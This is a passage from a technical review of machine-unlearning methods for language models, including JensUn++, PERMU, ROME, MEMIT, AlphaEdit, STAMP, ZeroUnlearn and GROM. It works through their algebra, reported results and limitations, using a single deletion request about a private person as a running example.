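These forget sets all had at least 400 questions about 25 related facts. Peleg and colleagues did not test unlearning with a single question, so any conclusion about one example is an inference from their results. If 400 direct questions were not enough for NPO and RMU to suppress the same facts in reversed questions, one direct question is unlikely to be enough. But over-forgetting might be milder with one example, since removing one fact should take less training than removing 25.

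### Refusing partway through an answer

JensUn++ gets more out of each forget answer than most methods do. It trains the model to respond with a fixed refusal, which for Llama is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution p for the next token and a target distribution q:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

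KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. On forget examples, q gives all its probability to the next token of the refusal. On retain examples, q is the original model's distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2, so the forget loss can't grow without limit, as it does in gradient ascent.

In half of the training draws, the refusal follows the question directly. In the rest, it follows the first i tokens of the original answer, where i is chosen with probability proportional to 1/i. If each word of Maya Taylor's answer is one token, the refusal comes after "She" in about 20 percent of draws, after "She is a" in 7 percent and after the complete answer in 3 percent. The loss also pushes the model toward "Unfortunately" at every earlier position in the partial answer. Ordinary refusal training has little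 effect once the model has begun with "She is a".

The delayed refusals were essential. When Peleg and colleagues left them out, the training loss fell below one millionth, but the model still produced 48 percent of the facts in the test. A near-zero loss on the forget examples is therefore poor evidence that the content is gone.

JensUn++ also rebalances the two losses during training by multiplying the forget loss by the ratio of the retain gradient's length to the forget gradient's length, both measured at the logits. Without this step, the forget gradient would dominate early in training and the retain gradient later. JensUn++ also pairs each retain question with a forget question in a similar format, so that the model cannot rely on format to decide when to refuse. With only one forget example, every retain question would be paired with the same forget question.

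When Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics from the Llama model one after another, JensUn++ left 3 percent of the facts recoverable, compared with 14 percent for JensUn. None of JensUn++'s answers to questions about the removed topics were gibberish, compared with 77 percent of JensUn's. Asking in French or Spanish and using common jailbreaks recovered no further facts. But in a separate test on the Challenger topic, further training on other data raised JensUn++'s worst case from 0 to 16 percent.

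With delayed refusals, a six-token answer gives seven places where the refusal can start. This provides extra training signal from one example, but all seven refusals follow the same question.

### Knowledge with more support

How far forgetting spreads also depends on how the model learned the fact. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four small GPT-2 models (20 to 210 million parameters) on 10,000 invented biographies. One-sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording. The models also learned to answer questions about half of the people, and could then answer about 80 percent of the questions about the rest. The researchers then made the models unlearn facts using only questions and answers, and tested whether they could still answer the questions and whether they could complete the biographies.

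With the smallest model, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on questions about employers to below 20 percent, both for people who appeared often and for those who appeared rarely. But the model still scored about 20 percentage points higher at completing the biographies of people who appeared often. Larger models suppressed the answers while keeping more of the biographies. When Krishnan and colleagues trained the models to answer "I don't know", biography completion never fell below 98 percent in either group. If the same happened with Maya Taylor's question, a stranger could still get her profession by typing the opening words of her staff page.

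Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect in OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each other in that data. For capitals, the median count was about 4,900 in the rare group and 1.7 million in the frequent group. They then tried to remove up to 100 rare or 100 frequent facts at a time. At similar levels of damage to its other abilities, the model answered reworded questions about frequent facts correctly more often than those about rare facts. Even when it failed the reworded questions about frequent facts, its score for judging the correct answer to be true did not fall below 99 percent. Both scores fell further for rare facts.

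Frequency may not be the only cause, since Beijing is connected to many more facts than the capital of Aruba is. Either way, a private person like Maya Taylor would presumably be an easier case than a celebrity.

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that models unlearned a fact more effectively when they had learned it from several paraphrases than from one description. This is a reason not to assume that more training text makes unlearning harder. In Krishnan and colleagues' experiment, the biographies that were repeated more often also had more varied wording, so the results don't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of wording. Someone making a deletion request can't change either, because the model has already learned the fact.

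### Rewording, reversal and inference

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 unlearning methods on questions related to the forgotten ones. If the forget question was "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", a test question might use another name for Charles, ask who Prince William's father is, or ask for the birthday of Charles's son. The last is a "one-hop" question, because the model has to identify the son before it can give his birthday.

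The table shows how much Llama-2-7B's answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The forget sets had between 73 and 259 questions. Wang, Jing and colleagues propose the PERMU method.

| Method | Reversed | Another name | One-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the forget set | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Gradient ascent | 84 | 92 | 99 |
| NPO | 85 | 92 | 99 |
| PERMU | 77 | 88 | 86 |

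Wang, Jing and colleagues conclude that existing methods typically erase only the exact wording. Their evidence for this is less clear than they suggest, because some of the methods hardly erased even the exact wording. On 50 questions about Harry Potter, gradient ascent left an overlap of 93.5 with the original wording and 93.1 with new wording. The researchers adjusted the learning rates to keep the models' general usefulness comparable, which may have limited the forgetting. They do not report scores on the original wording for the questions in the table, so it is unclear how much of the overlap reflects a failure to generalize.

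A model can still reveal facts it was meant to forget when a question is reworded. One example used ULD, which subtracts the predictions of a helper model trained to remember the forget set, to make a model forget facts about an invented author from *TOFU*. The model answered "travelogue" when asked about his genre in the original wording, but gave the correct answer, French literature, when the question was reworded.

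PERMU uses information already in the forget example, namely which words name the subject. It adds random noise to the vectors that represent those words, so the model has to predict an answer without recognizing the person. It then subtracts a tenth of the normal prediction from this noisy prediction and trains the model toward the result. Suppose that after "She is a" the model gives "lawyer" a probability of 0.80 normally and 0.10 when noise hides the name "Maya Taylor". The target for "lawyer" is then 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. General words that fit the sentence keep most of their probability.

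PERMU worked well on reworded questions when the forget set was small. With 40 *TOFU* questions, the correct answers had an average per-token probability of 15 percent after PERMU, the same as in a retrained model, compared with 29 percent after gradient ascent. With 200 questions, the figures were 30 percent for PERMU, 12 percent for the retrained model and 60 percent for gradient ascent. PERMU was much less effective when the new question was a logical consequence of the original (see table).

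A model may also be able to work out a fact from other facts that nobody asked it to forget. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a stricter goal for such cases. Let K be the set of facts in the model, U the facts that unlearning removes and R a set of rules for deducing one fact from others. Unlearning a fact k is "deep" if

k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

where Ω stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts. Unlearning is "superficial" if the model no longer contains k itself but k still follows. Suppose the model keeps the facts that Maya Taylor is a partner at a certain firm and that all the firm's partners are lawyers. Forgetting her profession is then superficial.

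A model could infer the unwanted fact from clues that don't prove it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a chief executive whose position a model could infer from reports that she attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes DUMIC, which looks for the chains of supporting facts that lead to the target and breaks them with a minimum cut, removing as little as possible. This still deletes facts outside the original request, which in Maya Taylor's case might include correct information about her firm.

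### When the model and the forget example are not enough

For record removal, the retraining standard at least sets a clear goal, but an algorithm can lack the information to reach it. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows this for "forget-only" unlearning, where the algorithm receives the trained model and the examples to delete but no retain data or records from training.

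Their simplest example is a classifier that labels every number at or above a threshold as positive. Training sets the threshold at the smallest positive example. Consider two datasets that share the positive example 3 but have different next points:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | 3 and 4 | 3 and 9 |
| Threshold after training | 3 | 3 |
| Example to delete | 3 | 3 |
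| Threshold after retraining | 4 | 9 |

The algorithm receives a threshold of 3 and a request to delete 3 for both datasets, so it must give the same output for both, or the same distribution of outputs if it uses randomness. The correct output is 4 for dataset A and 9 for dataset B, so either answer is wrong for one of them. The midpoint, 6.5, is wrong for both, and a random choice between 4 and 9 is wrong half the time.

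The probability requirement for unlearning makes this more precise. Many unlearning algorithms add random noise, so the fair comparison is with a retrained model that has gone through the same algorithm with nothing to delete. Suppose that the algorithm then moves the threshold by less than 2.5 at least 99 percent of the time. For dataset A the result is almost always between 1.5 and 6.5, and for dataset B between 6.5 and 11.5. These ranges don't overlap, so when the algorithm has to delete 3, its output must fall outside at least one of them with a probability of at least one half. For that dataset, the retrained model falls outside the range at most 1 percent of the time. The requirement then gives

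0.5 ≤ e^ε × 0.01 + δ

If δ is close to zero, ε must be at least about 3.9, which is a very weak guarantee. Radić and colleagues prove a more general bound using Rényi divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. It applies when training on any of several datasets gives the same model, but training on them after the same deletion gives clearly different models. Broadly, the guarantee has to be weaker if there are more such datasets, or if the algorithm changes models less when there is nothing to delete.

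The bound's two main assumptions are that the guarantee holds for every possible dataset and deletion request, and that the algorithm leaves a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. Without the second assumption, an algorithm could meet the requirement by ignoring its input and always returning the same useless model. For a hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, so no finite ε works for all datasets, even if each request deletes only one example.

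A learner can avoid the problem by storing more information. If the threshold model also kept a list of its positive examples, it could move its threshold to 4 or 9 as required. Radić and colleagues calculate how much extra information some learners need. In one case, ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) ends with all its weights at zero, so the weights contain no information about the training data. With 800 training examples, the learner would have to store at least 158 bits about those examples to handle single deletions exactly. Retain data could also supply the missing information, but a small sample helps only if it happens to include the right examples, which in dataset A means the 4.

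*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) identifies a related problem for models trained in several stages, as most language models are. If an unlearning method uses only gradients from the forget set, its result depends on the order of those stages, so a single method that ignores the order cannot match retraining in every case. The order also affects whether the probability removed from the unwanted content moves to paraphrases or to different concepts. Maya Taylor's example does not reveal her model's training history, which may influence whether the model switches from "lawyer" to "attorney" or to "baker".

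These limits apply to record removal, where the result must match a particular retrained model. If the algorithm only had to move the threshold away from 3, then 4, 6.5 and 9 would all be acceptable. Many models would not state Maya Taylor's profession, including one that refuses to answer, and an algorithm can aim for any of them without knowing what retraining would produce. Radić and colleagues say their results leave open whether such weaker forms of forgetting need much less stored information. They have not calculated their bounds for modern language models, which memorize a good deal of their training data. Nobody yet knows whether a deletion algorithm could reliably use what these models have memorized.

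## Editing the weights in closed form

Gradient methods need enough steps on the forget example and enough weight on it relative to the retain data. A closed-form edit needs no gradient steps and can avoid the weighting too. It solves an equation once for the change to a weight matrix, and a single example is enough to define that equation. But the edit still uses only the information in that example, so it can miss reworded questions just as training can.

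### One key, one equation

Most language models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the vector at each token separately. The MLP's last step, the down-projection, multiplies an input vector k, called the key, by a weight matrix W. The layer adds the product Wk to the model's running internal state, which the model later uses to compute next-token probabilities. In Maya Taylor's answer, the key at the position just before "lawyer" may produce an output that makes "lawyer" more likely.

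Adding a matrix P to W changes the output for this key by Pk. If the desired change is a vector d that points away from "lawyer", P should satisfy Pk = d. Many matrices do, so the task is to find one that hardly changes the outputs for other keys. GROM, the method of Batorski and colleagues, does this by minimizing a sum of squares. With one forget key, the sum is

(w_r / r) Σ ‖Px_i‖² + w ‖Pk − d‖² + μ ‖P‖²

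Here x₁, …, x_r are keys from the retain data, w_r and w are the weights on retaining and forgetting, and μ is a small positive number that discourages large edits. The gradient of this sum is linear in P, so setting it to zero gives a linear equation:

P(B + w kkᵀ) = w dkᵀ, where B = (w_r / r) Σ x_i x_iᵀ + μI

B measures how heavily the retained keys use each direction. Substituting P = c dkᵀB⁻¹ turns the left side into c(1 + wq) dkᵀ, where q = kᵀB⁻¹k. The equation therefore holds when c = w/(1 + wq), and the output for the forget key changes by

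Pk = wq / (1 + wq) × d

The edit achieves 90 percent of the intended change if wq is 9, but only 20 percent if wq is 0.25. The value of q is large when the retained keys have small components in the direction of the forget key. Suppose that the retained keys are (±2, ±1/3) in all four combinations, both weights are 1 and μ is negligible. B then has 4 and 1/9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A forget key of (0, 1) has q = 9, while a forget key of (1, 0), along which the retained keys have larger components, has q = 0.25.

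This calculation has no step count to set. The retain term is an average, so adding another thousand similar retain examples would barely change B and therefore barely dilute the edit.

The edit also changes the output for any other key x, by

Px = w kᵀB⁻¹x / (1 + wq) × d

In the example, the retained key (2, 1/3) moves by 30 percent of d if the forget key is (0, 1) and by 40 percent if it is (1, 0). Requesting a larger change could make up for a weak edit. To achieve the full d on the forget key (1, 0), the request would have to be five times as large, and the retained key would then move by twice d. If the forget key were (0, 1), achieving the full d would move the retained key by only a third of d. With a single forget key, w and the length of d affect only the strength of the edit. The retain data determine its pattern across other inputs, including reworded questions about Maya Taylor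 and questions about other lawyers.

A six-word answer gives about six keys, and the same algebra works for all of them together. But the equation controls the output of only one layer, and the other layers also affect whether the model stops producing "lawyer".

### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Closed-form editing began as a way to correct facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls facts. They added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, then restored individual internal states to see which ones brought back the correct answer. Restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the name had a strong effect, mainly through the MLP blocks.

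Their editing method, ROME, therefore uses the key at the end of the subject's name, which in this case is "Taylor". It averages that key over randomly generated preceding texts, then uses gradient descent to find an output vector v that makes the model give a new answer. Only the last step, the change to the weights, is in closed form:

P = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

ROME's formula is the single-key edit above with C in place of B, d = v − Wk, and a forget weight so large that the edit achieves the entire change. ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text.

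ROME has been tested directly on single facts. On a question-answering test with 10,000 records, it made GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, give the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. These tests inserted answers rather than removing them, and part of the method would hinder unlearning in the Maya Taylor example. While searching for v, ROME tries to preserve the model's predictions after "{subject} is a" so that the model keeps its general idea of the subject. After "Maya Taylor is a", it would try to preserve the prediction "lawyer".

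*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends the approach to thousands of facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as both balancing preservation against memorization. ROME requires the edit to produce the new output exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the squared error, which lets it solve for many facts at once. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

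MEMIT typically multiplies the average over retained keys by 15,000 and gives each new key a weight of 1. If a new key comes from the same distribution as the retained ones, wq averages the number of key dimensions divided by 15,000. Keys in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, have 16,384 dimensions, so wq is about 1.1 and a typical key gets about half of the change requested from each layer. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time and indeed found it less effective than ROME at installing the new answers. But MEMIT was less prone than ROME to having a single edit disable the model.

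AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restricts the edit to directions that preserved keys don't use. It collects 100,000 keys from Wikipedia facts, finds the directions in which they have almost no content, and projects the edit onto these directions, called the null space. For one key with no earlier edits, the algebra gives the same kind of fraction:

‖k′‖² / (1 + ‖k′‖²)

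where k′ is the part of the key in the null space. If "Taylor" has a key made up entirely of directions that the preserved keys use, k′ is zero and AlphaEdit changes nothing.

Fang and colleagues prove that the projection leaves the layer's outputs for preserved keys unchanged. In practice the null space is approximate, because they count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. The eigenvalue measures how much the preserved keys use that direction. The proof also doesn't cover facts outside the sample. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with the projection, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9 percent of cases, compared with 65.7 percent with MEMIT. But the projection-edited model's score on facts about similar subjects fell from 89.5 to 67.9.

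Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced both AlphaEdit results to within about one point. They found that AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer models and that its protection weakened after about 5,000 edits. Both papers tested long series of edits, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of a single edit.

### STAMP, step by step

STAMP, by Rachapudi and colleagues, solves a similar equation to make a model refuse. It is part of RePAIR, a pipeline that lets a user request deletion in ordinary conversation. Mistral-7B checks the recent turns for a request to forget something and extracts the question and answer. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B then writes the code that edits the user's model, Llama-3-8B.

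With STAMP, the pipeline detected 96.3 percent of requests, produced valid code 97.2 percent of the time and satisfied 98.9 percent of requests. The last figure is higher than the first, so it presumably covers only requests that had passed the earlier stages. If so, the pipeline succeeded about 93 percent of the time overall. Mistral-7B also judged these results, and another copy of it played the user. In the paper's example, the user asks the model to forget "everything about Maya Taylor", and the model then declines the request "Tell me about Maya Taylor." The same prompt had produced her profile before the edit, so the example doesn't show how the model responds to other questions.

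The edit uses three sets of text: the forget pair, a retain buffer with at most 10 percent of the remaining data, and 200 refusal prompts. Llama-3-8B is a base model without training in how to refuse. STAMP therefore takes advantage of its tendency to repeat its input, and prompts it with "I don't know". It records the MLP outputs for all three sets at a chosen layer and computes a steering vector:

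steering vector = average refusal output − average forget output

The target for each forget input is its old output plus the steering vector. Retain and refusal inputs keep their old outputs as targets. With many forget inputs, this moves the whole group toward refusal but keeps the differences within it. With only one, the old output cancels out, and the target is exactly the average refusal output.

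STAMP stacks the inputs as rows of a matrix X and the targets as rows of O′, then looks for new weights that satisfy XW_new = O′. Since X usually has no inverse, it uses a regularized pseudoinverse:

W_new = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀO′

Inverting this matrix takes a number of operations proportional to d³, where d is the length of an input vector. The low-rank version, STAMP-LR, approximates X as a product AB with a small inner dimension r, the rank. It then computes W_new = B⁺A⁺O′, where ⁺ denotes a pseudoinverse, so it only has to invert r × r matrices. With d = 4,096 and r = 128, the paper's operation-count formulas imply about a thousand times less arithmetic. But the time for the main biology test fell only from 7.1 to 4.3 minutes, so most of the run time probably goes to other work, such as recording activations.

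Rachapudi and colleagues chose layer 7 because activations on hazardous biology questions differed most from refusal activations at that layer. They tested different settings on a set of invented personal profiles, measuring how much the model's answers overlapped with the original answers. Overlap on the profiles to be forgotten was zero in every setting. Editing only layer 7 gave an overlap of 0.85 on the retained profiles, compared with 0.88 for editing all layers, and took roughly a quarter of the time.

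With STAMP-LR, reducing the retain data to 10 percent lowered the overlap on retained profiles only from 0.90 to 0.88. The paper calls this stable, but perplexity on short stories rose from 5.01 before unlearning to 7.07 with all the retain data and 8.83 with 10 percent of it.

### Gaps in STAMP's derivation

The derivation treats an MLP block as one matrix, but a block in Llama-3-8B has three:

output = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

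Here σ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. Rachapudi and colleagues say that STAMP edits all three matrices, but their equation produces a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. None of the three has that shape, because the block's internal vectors have 14,336 components. The equation could work for W_down if X contained that matrix's own inputs. For the other two, a planned change would still have to pass through σ and the multiplication.

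Batorski and colleagues make this point about linear edits in general and recommend editing only matrices whose output the model uses directly. When they applied GROM to W_up instead of W_down, its combined score for forgetting and utility fell from 0.75 to 0.41 on the 400-question *TOFU* task. The drop was smaller on the 200-question task, from 0.79 to 0.75.

A second problem follows from the formula, although Rachapudi and colleagues do not discuss it. STAMP's equation replaces the old matrix instead of adding a correction to it. Suppose that inputs have two components and that the old matrix returns every input unchanged. The only collected input is (1, 0), and its target is also (1, 0), so the right edit is to do nothing. If λ is tiny, the formula gives

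W_new ≈ [1 0; 0 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The input (1, 0) still produces (1, 0), but (0, 1) now produces (0, 0). The edit has erased a direction only because it was absent from the collected inputs. Adding a correction avoids this:

W_new = W_old + (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ(O′ − XW_old)

In the example, O′ equals XW_old, so the correction is zero. In STAMP's formula, λ penalizes large weights, whereas in GROM and the corrected formula it penalizes large changes to the weights.

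How much this matters depends on the number of input vectors. STAMP's single-example test used at most 500 retain questions, 200 refusal prompts and one forget question. If each contributed one vector, the vectors would span at most 701 of the 4,096 input dimensions, and the formula would erase at least 3,395. If STAMP recorded a vector for every token, the formula might erase far fewer. The paper does not specify which it did.

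The number of retained vectors also affects dilution, because STAMP's formula sums over them instead of averaging. The forget input gets a fraction q/(1 + q) of the intended change, where q shrinks as more similar retained vectors are added. With 700 retained vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the forget input almost certainly has a component outside their span, so q can be very large and the fraction close to 1. But with ten times as many retained vectors as dimensions, a typical forget input would get only about 10 percent of the change.

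The low-rank version restricts the new matrix even more, because a matrix built with r = 8 can produce outputs in only eight dimensions. Low ranks seem to damage other knowledge rather than leave forgetting incomplete, as one would expect if the formula erases directions. In the paper's table, overlap on the forget profiles is 0.00 at every rank from 8 to 128, while overlap on the retained profiles rises from 0.72 to 0.88. These figures conflict with the statement in the paper's text that ranks below 64 leave some of the forget content behind.

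Other results suggest that the experiments did not follow the formula literally. Replacing the matrices in every layer with ones that erase most directions would probably ruin the model, yet editing all layers gave an overlap of 0.88 on retained profiles and a perplexity of 6.02. The code might add a correction or collect many more vectors than described.

Of the newer unlearning methods here, only STAMP has been tested with one forget example. It removed the answer, but the damage to other knowledge in that test is uncertain. The algebra supports a single-key edit in general, but it does not support STAMP's published formula for replacing the matrix.

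### ZeroUnlearn

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, apply a null-space projection to a layer's outputs rather than its keys. They multiply the old weights from the left by a matrix D, so the new weights are DW. Suppose the layer's old output for a forget key is m. With one forget example, ZeroUnlearn builds the projection

N = I − mmᵀ / ‖m‖²

which removes any component along m. It forces D to have the form ND̃ and solves for D̃ in closed form. The equation steers the forget key toward a neutral output, such as one that ends the reply, and tries to preserve the outputs for 100,000 sampled keys.

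The projection works with any number of retained keys, but it applies to every input. After the edit, the layer can no longer produce any output along m. If the output for another lawyer points partly in the same direction as Maya Taylor's, the edit removes that part too. D also acts only on outputs, so two keys that had the same output before the edit will still have the same output after it. Lin and colleagues argue that removing a few directions out of thousands does little damage. This is plausible for one example, but the damage also depends on how much other knowledge uses the removed direction.

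Their main tests removed 50 facts at a time, with ten random selections. The table shows results for Qwen-3-4B on facts from CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits. The first two numeric columns show how often the model still gave the original answers, the third shows its accuracy on neighboring facts (all three in percent), and the last shows its perplexity on general text.

| Method | Original question | Reworded question | Neighboring facts | Perplexity |
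|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.4 | 14.1 | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | over 1,000 |
| ROME | 14.2 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 0.8 | 3.8 | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.6 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 11.2 |

Lin and colleagues stress how much better ZeroUnlearn did than gradient ascent, but gradient ascent destroyed the model, probably because it ran for too long. ROME changed surprisingly few answers for a method that can replace almost any single fact, and it may not have been used well in the comparison. MEMIT and AlphaEdit removed nearly as much as ZeroUnlearn and preserved more of the neighboring facts. The original model gave only about one in seven of the answers it was supposed to forget, so there was little to remove for most of the requests.

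Lin and colleagues also tested removing 10 to 1,000 facts from Llama-3.2-3B. On CounterFact, the model gave the original answer 1.0 percent of the time after removal of 10 facts, 0.4 percent after 50 and 6.7 percent after 1,000. Accuracy on neighboring facts fell from 20.6 percent after 10 removals to 14.9 percent after 50 and 12.2 percent after 1,000. This drop in accuracy fits the geometry, because each additional fact can remove another output direction.

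ZeroUnlearn was much less effective on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. With 50 facts to unlearn, it reduced how often the model gave the original answers only from about 33 to 28 percent. With 10 facts, the rate was 25 percent, but the standard deviation across selections of facts was almost 14 points.

Lin and colleagues did not test ZeroUnlearn with one fact. The CounterFact trend suggests that removing one fact would do little damage to neighboring facts. The algebra guarantees that the edited layer's output has no component along m, but on ZsRE the model still gave most of its original answers.

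### GROM

GROM applies the least-squares equation to every token in the forget answers. Its usual target lowers the probability of the original next token:

d = −β α u

The vector u is the direction that most directly raises that token's logit, β is the edit's strength, and α is the token's weight. For "lawyer", the edit subtracts a multiple of the vector the model uses to score "lawyer". For multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, Batorski and colleagues instead push the layer's output in a fixed random direction, because lowering the probability of particular words has little effect when the answer is a letter.

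The token weight compares how often a token occurs in the forget and retain data:

α = max(0, 1 − share of retain tokens / share of forget tokens)

In a large forget set, "a" is about as common as in the retain set, so it gets a weight near zero. This comparison hardly works with one short answer, because each word of "She is a lawyer in Dubai" makes up one-sixth of the forget tokens. If "a" makes up 2.5 percent of the retain tokens, its weight is 0.85, not much less than the weight of "lawyer", which would be close to 1. Someone using GROM on this answer would have to choose the weights differently.

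The forget weight β would also need adjusting. GROM divides it by the number of forget tokens, so a token in one six-word answer counts hundreds of times as much as a token among several thousand. A value tuned on a large forget set might produce a much stronger change than intended.

Batorski and colleagues' method, GROM, edits late layers that contribute most to the forget tokens, one after another, and recomputes the keys after each edit. On the 200-question *TOFU* task with Llama-2-7B, GROM reduced the average probability of the forget answers to almost zero and left the model's utility unchanged at 0.62. It took 1.8 minutes, compared with 2.6 for SimNPO. But it went too far by the retraining standard, since its answers overlapped with the originals by only 5 percent, compared with 39 percent for the retrained model.

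The utility score can also fail to reflect damage. On the 400-question task with a one-billion-parameter model, the score stayed at 0.60, but overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.80 to 0.63 on questions about real authors and from 0.83 to 0.71 on questions about world facts.

The retain weight affected the results as the single-key formula predicts. When Batorski and colleagues set it to zero in the 400-question task, GROM removed almost all the forget answers, but the model's utility fell to zero. When they raised it to 1,600, most of the forgetting disappeared. Values from 50 to 200 worked reasonably well.

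On ZsRE, GROM removed 50 facts far more effectively than ZeroUnlearn had. Llama-3.2-3B went from giving the original answers 33 percent of the time to 4 percent, on both the original and reworded questions, while its accuracy on neighboring facts stayed at 28 percent. But in this test GROM edited only the final matrix, which converts the model's internal state into logits. The internal activations for a given text didn't change, so the edit blocked the answers only at the output. Anyone with the original matrix could undo the edit by restoring it.

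In another test, Batorski and colleagues used 4-bit quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight as one of 16 levels. Earlier work had found that such rounding can bring back forgotten content, which Batorski and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning changes so small that rounding erases them. The table shows how much of the forget text models recited in the two MUSE tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

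| Model | News, full precision | News, 4-bit | Books, full precision | Books, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.3 | 45.8 | 99.6 | 94.5 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 19.7 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 38.7 | 0.0 | 72.5 |
| GROM | 15.7 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Rounding the weights restored much of the unlearned text after SimNPO but not after GROM. This is good evidence that GROM's edits survive rounding when the forget set is a large collection of text. An edit for one short answer might change individual weights much less, and nobody has tested whether it would survive rounding.

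Because GROM has an explicit formula, Batorski and colleagues can also calculate how leaving one example out of the forget set would change the edit. Once the full edit has been computed, this requires inverting only a 6 × 6 matrix for a six-token answer. The most influential example accounted for 17 percent of the edit's size with 40 forget examples and 4 percent with 400. Examples with more distinctive words had more influence. How firmly the model had memorized an answer made almost no difference, so GROM avoids the slow start of gradient ascent but also doesn't adjust the edit to how firmly each answer is memorized.

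The smallest forget sets Batorski and colleagues tested were these 40 examples and the 50 ZsRE facts, so only the algebra supports the claim that GROM would work with one example. With a single forget example, removing it would leave no edit. That example and the settings chosen for it would determine everything the model forgets.

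## Finding or writing more forget text

When one example is not enough to identify what to remove, a company can search the training data for other passages with the same content, or have a language model write some, before it runs any unlearning algorithm. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, call the choice of text for an unlearning request "forget-set curation". They built a benchmark, CleanSlate, to test it on 4,616 songs from the American Billboard charts and 50 books, mostly from the free library Project Gutenberg.

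### How a text spreads through training data

Someone who wants a model to stop reciting a song can supply the lyrics, but the model may have learned them from many other documents. Jha and colleagues searched a collection of text used in the later stages of training the OLMo 3 models. Exact matches of at least five words covered 94 percent of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and matches of at least 25 words covered 56 percent. The matches came from at least 147 documents. Lines from the song also appear in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a programming answer that uses them as filler, and a sandwich review. Across all the works they searched for, the median number of documents retrieved was 119.

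Some of the matching text is older than the work. About 20 percent of the Weeknd's "Red Terror" matches runs of seven or more words in the same collection. The collection ends before the song's release, but the song quotes a poem from 1910. A forget set built from those matches would target the poem too. Two models could also complete parts of a song released after their training. Its chorus is so repetitive that a model can predict the second half of a passage from the first, so no search can find a source for those completions.

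### Searching for the forget set

CleanSlate cuts each work into overlapping passages of 200 characters. A passage counts as extractable if the model, given the first 100 characters, assigns a probability of at least 0.1 percent to the next 100. Each unlearning request covers 50 works that the model can partly reproduce (38 for OLMo-3-7B), so the benchmark does not test a request to forget a single song.

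Jha and colleagues compared two search methods. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks texts by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight. Infini-gram finds the longest exact matches of at least 20 characters. Each search contributed at most 128 passages per work. A third method, called "evaluation-aware", used every passage of the requested works, including those in the test, without searching. Jha and colleagues do not consider it practical, although anyone who has the lyrics could split them into passages the same way.

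The table gives averages over six models after unlearning with SimNPO. The first two numeric columns show the reduction in extractable passages, and the last two show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Source of forget text | Requested works | Works to keep | Questions about the works | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining data | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| BM25, later training data | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
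| Infini-gram, later training data | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| The works' own passages | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

The averages hide large differences between models. When BM25 was used to find forget text in pretraining data, OLMo-3-7B lost only 1 percent of the passages it was meant to forget. OLMo-3-32B lost 43 percent of the passages to forget and 31 percent of the passages to keep, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 29 percent of those to forget and 51 percent of those to keep. Training on the works' own passages also lowered Llama's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks by 38 points, but lowered OLMo-3-7B's by only 0.1 points.

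Part of the gap between searching for text and using the works themselves probably comes from the number of training steps. For OLMo-3-32B, BM25 found 2,737 passages in the pretraining data, while the works themselves supplied 67,323. Both runs lasted one epoch, so the run on the works had about 25 times as many steps.

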